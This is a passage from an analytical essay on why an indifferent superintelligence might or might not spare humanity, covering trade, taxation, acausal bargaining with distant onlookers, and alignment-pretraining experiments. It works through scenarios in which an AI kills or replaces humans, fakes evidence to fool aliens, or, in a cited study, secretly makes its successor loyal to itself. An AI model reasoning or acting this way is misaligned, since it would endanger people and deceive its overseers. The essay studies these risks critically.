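Suppose an hour of computing lets the system produce either 1,000 units of research or 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 10 kilograms of zinc in an hour of work. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each kilogram of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. If the system trades the person 1 unit of research for each kilogram of zinc, both are better off than if each worked alone.

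This doesn't guarantee that the person earns enough to live on. Econlib notes that comparative advantage implies two parties can gain from trade, but doesn't determine how they will divide the gains. People also use resources, such as land, that a superintelligence could use for other things. There are about 0.2 hectares of cropland for each person alive. Solar panels covering that area could supply an average of around 80 kilowatts, about 800 times the power a human body uses. With today's chips, that could run perhaps 80 times as much computation as a human brain performs, by one common but very uncertain estimate. If a superintelligence would pay more for the land than a person could earn by working, people without property could no longer afford to eat.

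People who owned land could become very rich by selling or renting it, as long as the system respected their property. But the theorem compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a much stronger party can also take what it wants. European colonists in North America traded extensively with Native Americans and later seized most of their land. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers switched from trading to raiding partly because a standing army made fighting cheaper for them.

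A common reply to hopes of trading with AI is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, lists many jobs that ants could do well, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and delivering glue to cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, less than a human cleaner charges. She thinks the reason people don't hire ants is that they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay. An AI could talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't exist.

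Communication also makes a simpler bargain possible. If people could persuade ants to leave their kitchens in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain, even if the ants had no useful skills. Humans could similarly offer a superintelligence land or an end to their resistance in exchange for their lives. But the humans would need somewhere else to go, and their offer would be worth less as their resistance became less dangerous.

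Grace concedes that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. But she claims this may happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so humans could remain useful in several niche ways for a while.

### Taxing instead of stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that can rob people. In the model, it gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. If a government can credibly punish theft, the superintelligence trades for the zinc. If the superintelligence is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival one, it takes only part of what they produce, so that they stay.

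In a harsher case, a single superintelligence rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can take everything now, after which people produce much less, or it can tax them lightly enough that they keep working. Let S be what it gets from taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year from taxing. The discount factor δ measures its patience. If δ is 0.9, it values something it will receive next year at 90% of the same thing today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

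δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the system will tax people when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and compares such a system to an autocrat who looks after his tax base.

Even a system that deals with humans only once may choose not to rob them. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which leaves little to steal. The system may then pay in advance for what it wants. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. He concludes that a system would prey fully on humans only if they can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

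This conclusion follows from his assumptions, but they leave out the option that worries most people, which is to replace humans with machines. Suppose the system can take the 10 in the first year, spend 15 on machines, and get 8 from them every year after that. The total value of each plan, counting all future years, is then:

| Discount factor δ | Tax humans | Steal everything | Replace humans |
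|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | −1.6 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | 67 |

An impatient system steals, and a moderately patient one taxes. A very patient one replaces humans with machines, because it will benefit from the higher output for so long that the cost of the machines hardly matters. With these numbers, it does so once δ is above about 0.85. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because the system has no better use for their land than letting them work it.

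Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that the system would want human output, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But it could build simple machines to make zinc, just as people use tractors without diverting engineers to plough fields. He also considers a system that needs nothing from humans but harms them with pollution. He suggests that they could pay it to stop, but they would need something it wanted and couldn't just take.

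The model also gives an owner a reason to look after workers, but not to leave them free. Thompson says that it applies equally well to slavery, and that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that increased output. In the 18th century, Caribbean sugar planters often worked enslaved people to death instead, because the slave trade made it cheaper to replace them than to keep them healthy.

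### Onlookers

A superintelligence might also spare humans because someone else could reward it for doing so or punish it for killing them. This could be aliens, other AIs, or the operators of a simulation that the superintelligence didn't know it was in.

Turchin has put rough numbers on this. He thinks a young AI should give at least a 10% chance to being in a simulation and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. In each case, he gives a 10% chance that preserving humans would make a difference to the AI's survival:

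(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.02

By this estimate, sparing humans removes a 2% risk to the AI. If everything the AI could gain beyond the Earth is worth a billion Earths, removing that risk is worth 20 million Earths. The AI could then accept almost a 2% chance of humans shutting it down. If option value were its only reason for sparing them, it could accept a chance of only about 1 in 12 billion.

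The four inputs are guesses, but a bigger problem is that Turchin counts only onlookers who want humans to survive. The operators of a simulation might be looking for a ruthless AI, or an alien AI might see sparing humans as a sign of weakness. If 55% of the onlookers who cared would reward sparing humans and 45% would reward killing them, the benefit would fall from 2% to 0.2%. That would still be worth two million Earths. But the split is a guess about unknown minds, and if the percentages were reversed, the superintelligence would have an equally large reason to kill everyone.

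There is some reason to expect the balance to favour humans. An alien AI that serves the species that built it might well distrust an AI that killed its own makers, and it is harder to see who would benefit from demanding that humans die. A system that was unsure could also spare humans for now and kill them later if it learned that the onlookers preferred this. This is the option value argument again, applied to knowledge about aliens instead of knowledge about living things.

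### How an AI would reason about distant observers

An onlooker could give the system a reason to keep humans without being able to reach it. Suppose people in some distant part of reality have built an AI that serves them. They want humans everywhere to survive, so they will make paperclips if they predict that a paperclip maximiser elsewhere will spare its makers. Miller and Turchin describe a bargain of this kind, known as acausal trade because the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. If sparing humans loses the maximiser 1 unit of paperclips and the distant people make 5 in return, the trade produces a net gain of 4 units.

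A policy of sparing one's makers to satisfy other civilisations is sometimes called "preserve progenitors". Whether a maximiser would adopt it here depends on its decision theory, meaning its rule for choosing between acts:

- Under causal decision theory, it picks the act that causes the best results. Nothing it does can affect people it can never reach, so sparing humans just loses it 1 unit.
- Under evidential decision theory, it picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If sparing humans is reliable evidence that the distant people are making paperclips, sparing is better by 4 units. But killing humans might also be evidence that it is the kind of ruthless agent that tends to survive, and that could tip the choice the other way.
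- Under functional decision theory, it chooses as if deciding for every place where someone runs or predicts its reasoning. The distant people are predicting that reasoning, so it spares humans and gains 4 units.

A causal reasoner could still spare humans if it expected to meet aliens who would punish it, or thought it was in a simulation whose operators would respond to its actions. The bargain with people it can never reach works only for the other two kinds of reasoner, and only if those people exist, predict correctly and honor it.

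In another version of the argument, an AI that spares its makers should expect similar AIs to spare theirs. That may be true, but an AI indifferent to other species gains nothing from their survival. It would want other superintelligences to treat it well, and it could encourage that by dealing fairly with them alone, without sparing humans. Governments also distinguish between how a country treats them and how it treats other species. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling in 2010 and won in 2014, but the two countries remained close partners throughout, and Japan resumed commercial whaling in 2019.

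### What the onlookers could check

Aliens would probably find it hard to tell how a superintelligence had treated a species many light-years away. The economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly and visibly, suggests that humanity's descendants might meet others in hundreds of millions of years. By then, the superintelligence could have killed everyone and invented a history in which they flourished. Or it could keep a small population and force them to look happy. If aliens expected such fakes, they might ignore any evidence about humans, and the superintelligence would gain nothing from them by sparing humans. Simulators would be harder to fool, since they could inspect everything in the simulation.

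Two superintelligences might also have better ways to establish trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could examine each other's minds or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. But each might be unwilling to reveal its weaknesses to a stranger, and a more advanced mind could disguise its goals. A large, free population of humans would then be useful evidence of restraint, because a system that didn't expect to benefit from restraint would be unlikely to keep one. This evidence would be weaker the less the superintelligence gave up by sparing the Earth.

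Some onlookers might be satisfied with records of humans. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* gives the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares can think of in which humans live on. In it, an AI kills everyone but keeps records, and aliens later buy a copy and run digital versions of people for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

Turchin would try to prevent that outcome by stating the terms in advance. People could promise that if they ever build a friendly AI, it will simulate unfriendly ones and reward those that spare humanity. He would specify that merely freezing everyone doesn't count as sparing them. He calls this approach "plan D", a fallback if alignment, a pause in AI development, and attempts to contain or destroy a dangerous AI have all failed.

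### How the reasons compare

The need for human labour would protect people most early on, when option value would protect them least because humans could still switch the system off. The protection from labour would weaken as robots took over the work. If the system was then safe from shutdown, sparing humans would carry little risk, but it might already have learned most of what it wanted from them. Onlookers could give it a reason to keep humans for far longer than the other reasons would last, though it is hardest to know what they would want.

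| Reason | What it protects | How many humans | For how long | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | Living things that might prove useful | Enough to preserve useful variety, possibly far fewer than today | Until further learning isn't worth the delay | A good archive, fast learning or a risk of shutdown |
| Curiosity | Whatever the system finds interesting in people | A few thousand, or a civilisation if it wants to see what humans become | Until it understands them or finds something more interesting | Simulations and artificial puzzles |
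| Human labour | Workers and the people who support them | Possibly billions at first | Probably years or decades | Robots |
| Checking for errors | People who can find the system's mistakes | A few thousand | Until it can build independent testers | AI testers with varied designs |
| Cooling the Earth | Plants, algae and microbes | None | While the system needs the Earth's surface | A sunshade or a move into space |
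| Trade and taxation | People who produce more than their land and energy could yield in other uses | Anywhere from none to billions | Until machines are more profitable | Replacement by machines, or theft by an impatient system |
| Onlookers | Whatever the onlookers would reward | From none, if records are enough, to everyone | Possibly hundreds of millions of years | Faked evidence, or onlookers who want the opposite |

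## Why such predictions are unreliable

Nearly everyone who has looked for reasons a superintelligence would keep humans has hoped to find some. These reasons often share assumptions, and many depend on small probabilities that nobody can check. Confident predictions of extinction have some of the same problems.

### Looking for reasons to believe something

A commenter told Turchin that his arguments were weak evidence because he had a stake in the answer. Someone who would argue against exterminating humans whether or not the case was sound gives little information by arguing it. Turchin answered that some of what he wrote doesn't depend on his motives. For example, if he offers an AI ten paperclips for sparing him, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep his side of the deal. The commenter replied that a biased author could also make deals in bad faith, or choose questions that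 manipulate the reader. Turchin still thought it was better to analyse arguments than to discount them in advance.

Turchin put the chance that sparing humans would matter to the operators of a simulation at 10%, and he wanted the number to be high. His motive is relevant because nobody can check this estimate the way a reader can check a mathematical proof, without knowing anything about its author.

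The number of arguments is even weaker evidence. Suppose a determined author has a 99% chance of finding forty arguments for a conclusion if it is true and a 95% chance if it is false. A reader who thought the conclusion 50% likely should raise that only to 51% after learning that the author found forty.

Turchin tells the AI to imagine all possible reasons to preserve humans and act accordingly, and he thinks there are probably infinitely many. This search is one-sided, since an AI could just as easily list reasons to convert the Earth. James Miller, who co-wrote the 2023 letter, got one of his reasons from ChatGPT. Miller (2023), *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, suggests in one paragraph that superintelligences might converge on cooperating with each other and with humans. Miller discloses in a footnote that ChatGPT wrote the whole paragraph when he asked it for more material.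 The idea could still be right, but ChatGPT could also have argued the opposite if asked.

### Small probabilities on both sides

Anyone can easily invent a small probability that favours either answer. Turchin describes a LessWrong user's suggestion that a benevolent superintelligence may already dominate the universe, so a new AI would find it futile to oppose it. He admits that this suggestion could backfire if the new AI concluded that a rogue AI was in charge instead.

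He also worries that someone could manipulate future AIs by publishing false claims for them to read. To prevent this, he makes such claims himself. He lists several statements, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that all other "simulation prophets" are phony, and asserts that at least one statement on the list is true. A rival could publish the same list with the opposite instructions, and an AI would have little reason to believe one over the other.

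Turchin's best answer to this symmetry is that a system can postpone killing humans but can't undo it. That is true only while the system is still able to kill them. In the worked example, where life has a 1% chance of being valuable, waiting was better than converting the Earth if humans had less than about a 7.3% chance of stopping the system in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year, perhaps because people are building a rival. If the system loses 0.01 by waiting, however long it waits, the results are:

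| Years until the system learns the truth | Chance that humans stop it first | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.079 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.047 |
| 6 | 6.2% | 1.013 |
| 7 | 12.2% | 0.947 |
| 8 | 23.4% | 0.825 |

Converting at once yields 1, so the system should wait only if it expects an answer within six years. It could wait for a while and then give up, but by then it would have run part of the risk, and people might have made themselves harder to kill.

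If the same yearly risks come in reverse order, starting at 3.2% and halving every year, the total risk after six years is still 6.2%. But it never rises above about 6.3%, so the system can wait indefinitely. Turchin's asymmetry therefore depends on whether humans become more or less dangerous over time.

He expects humans to become less dangerous to an AI over time. An AI depends on human labour at first, but he thinks that by the time it can manage without people, it might be a cloud of tiny robots in the ocean that even nuclear weapons couldn't destroy. He concludes that there would probably be no period in which an AI could survive without humans but was still vulnerable to them, and that any such period would be very short.

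This assumes that a system would become independent and invulnerable at the same time. A system with enough robots to run its own power stations might still lose to another superintelligence that people built a year later. Once everything beyond the Earth is at stake, the system could accept only a risk far below 7.3%, so even a short dangerous period could be enough reason to act.

### Forty arguments or one

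Turchin admits that many of his arguments are weak, but he has collected around forty and hopes that at least one will work. Suppose each has a 2% chance of giving an AI a good enough reason to spare humans. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Now suppose all forty arguments need the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true. If each argument has a 20% chance of succeeding when the assumption holds, its overall chance is still 2%. At least one of the forty is almost certain to succeed if the assumption is true, but they all fail if it is false, so the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%.

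| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one argument succeeds |
|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 55% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the forty arguments are worth no more than one.

Turchin's arguments share assumptions. Those about simulations and aliens mostly depend on an observer who wants humans to survive. He says that his letter won't work on an AI designed to ignore every argument in the style of Pascal's wager, on one that wrongly believes it is already benevolent, or on an optimising process that isn't an agent. Any of these cases would defeat most of his forty arguments. He gives the letter a 1% chance of success, which is much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

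The option value argument fails if any of its six premises is false. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. Shared assumptions could raise that chance, up to 80% if the premises were either all true or all false. But some premises make others less likely, which could lower the chance below 26%. For example, a system that will learn a great deal later is also likely to find out soon whether it needs living things, and to work out how to store them.

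### How people have treated endangered species

Humans are the only planners known to have considered the future value of other species, and their record is mixed. In 1975, the US government listed the snail darter, a three-inch fish, as endangered. Biologists knew of it only in one stretch of the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam. According to Open Casebook, the government expected the reservoir to destroy the fish's habitat completely. The first court to hear the case let construction continue, partly because stopping it would waste $53 million.

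Higher courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court ruled for the fish in June 1978. Congress then created a committee that could exempt projects from the law protecting endangered species. According to the US Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee's staff compared finishing the dam with partly removing it and letting the river run free, and found that the two options had similar economic benefits and costs. In January 1979, all seven members voted against an exemption.

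Five months later, according to EBSCO, Tennessee's members of Congress attached a clause to a spending bill on an afternoon when few other members were present. The clause allowed the agency to finish the dam regardless of other laws. President Carter signed the bill, and the floodgates closed in November. Congress had overridden a species' protection even though the committee's staff had found no clear economic gain from doing so.

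The legislators argued that the fish would survive because biologists had already moved some to another river. Their reasoning resembles that of a system that converts the Earth and relies on its archive. The gamble succeeded, and biologists later found more snail darters elsewhere. In 2025, researchers concluded that the snail darter was a population of another fish rather than a separate species, which nobody knew in 1979.

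On the same day that it refused to exempt Tellico, the committee approved the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened a stopping place of the whooping crane, a species with only about 115 birds left in the wild. The builders had to limit how much water they used and set up a $7.5 million fund for the cranes' habitat. This is closer to the choice one would make under the theory of option value, since the builders got their dam but paid to keep the cranes.

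In 2010, governments agreed on 20 international goals for protecting biodiversity by 2020. The final report card, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nature* (2020), lists six as partially achieved and none as fully achieved. The goals were divided into 60 parts. Dialogue Earth's *World has failed on biodiversity targets* reports that governments achieved seven of these and made some progress on 38, while 13 showed no progress or got worse.

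In 2022, governments adopted 23 new biodiversity targets for 2030. A UN report released in October 2026 found the world on course to meet only one of them, which concerns the effects of climate change on biodiversity, according to Down To Earth's *CBD COP17*. Some others are close. The Straits Times' *World faces nature reality check at UN biodiversity conference* says governments will probably protect 27.5% of land by 2030, against a target of 30%. But they also spend about $500 billion a year subsidising activities that damage nature, more than twice the $200 billion a year they hope to raise to protect it.

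A superintelligence acting alone might preserve species better than humans have, because much of the human failure comes from conflicting interests. A farmer who clears a forest keeps the profit, while everyone shares the loss of whatever lived there. A single system would keep the profit but also bear the whole loss. But many people want to save species for their own sake, and an indifferent system would lack that motive. The human record is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, though it counts against assuming that any planner who understands option value will act on it.

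### Confident predictions of extinction

People who predict extinction also have to infer from general principles how an unknown mind would behave. Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Nobody has observed such an AI, so Soares, like Turchin, can't check his prediction against real cases.

His prediction has the advantage that he doesn't have to know how a system would use the Earth. Humans need food, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, so many different uses would kill them. But he still has to assume that the system would use the Earth heavily and that nobody would give it a sufficient reason to hold back. His conclusion also covers only indifferent systems. If there were a 50% chance that the first superintelligence was indifferent, and a 90% chance that an indifferent one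 would kill everyone, the chance of extinction by that route would be 45%.

More facts about current AI might not settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of the 2023 letter, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the paper doesn't try to judge who was right.

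Another method is to ask how often comparable things have happened. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collects sets of events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble and uses them to estimate a starting probability. He admits that he is sometimes "a bit fast and loose" with his model and encourages readers to adjust the results by intuition. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison is used, since no invention has wiped out humanity but humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

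Miller cautiously puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40%. Despite the letter, he still thinks extinction is more likely than not.

Miller's hopes depend largely on there being several superintelligences. Killing humans and taking their property would set a precedent that a stronger group could later use against any superintelligence, so each might respect human property to protect its own. Miller cites the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people don't murder rich old people for their money. Morality is part of the reason, but everyone who benefits from markets also benefits from secure property. Superintelligences might want markets too, because prices reflect how scarce things are and what others would give for them.

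Miller warns against relying on this. One superintelligence might eliminate the others, or several might run markets without humans. If superintelligences could read each other's code well enough to make binding agreements, they could form an alliance that excluded people. He therefore suggests that if humans can't build superintelligences that humans understand, it might be better to build ones that can't understand themselves either. A commenter doubted that people who couldn't build the first kind could build the second, and Miller agreed this might be right.

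He gives a calculation for only one part of his estimate. He allows a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop an AI from exterminating humans, and a 50% chance that they would do so without causing human extinction themselves:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

He treats this as a minimum chance of survival. But the inputs are guesses, and they also imply a 2.5% chance that aliens would stop the AI by wiping humans out. His thoughts on simulations are also mixed. If people who aligned a superintelligence are simulating their own history, we may be in a simulation of that success, but if paperclip maximisers are running simulations to learn about rivals they might meet in space, he thinks our fate appears sealed.

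### Whether published arguments could change AI

Predictions about AI may also affect how AI behaves, because developers train language models on text from the internet. Turchin hoped an AI would read his letter and find it persuasive. He also mentioned the option of adding the desired bias to an AI's training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this second route in *Alignment Pretraining*. They focused on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most material about AI filtered out. The last two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news stories, research papers and film plots. These documents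 depicted misaligned AIs for one version and well-behaved AIs for the other.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Situations resembling the synthetic documents | Other situations |
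|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing existing writing about AI made the model choose better, which gives some support to Turchin's worry that such writing could make AI more dangerous. But adding good examples helped far more than removing text, and adding bad examples had only a small effect, which disappeared in the other situations.

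The benefit lasted when the researchers gave all four versions the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on good examples. Oddly, the version trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad examples may make bad behaviour easier to correct in later training.

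In their test, the models only chose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The models were too small to attempt such tasks. The further training left out methods that leading developers now use, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

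A published letter would be a tiny part of any model's training. The synthetic documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to more than 200,000 letters the length of Turchin's if his is about 25,000 tokens long. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit with less than a tenth as much synthetic text by adding it near the end of training, but that is still about 20,000 letters. Developers could easily add that much text at that stage on purpose, but someone posting on a forum could not.

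The timing of the text in training may also matter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the documents in pretraining. When the researchers added the same reflections only in a later stage, the model followed the intended principles less well and did no better on dilemmas about AI risk. Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones, so the best timing is unsettled.

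The form of the training text could matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests whether models learn values more robustly from ordinary documents than from questions and answers. The paper's reasoning is that a model can learn questions and answers as narrow patterns but has to extract more general ideas from documents.

That could be a problem for the letters because of the general idea a model might take from them. The helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The letters, by contrast, address an AI that will kill everyone unless someone convinces it that this would be a mistake by its own standards. A model that learned to act like that AI might spare people only while it expected to gain from them. If a model instead learned to care about people, it would no longer be indifferent,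 so its good behaviour would not be evidence for the option value argument.
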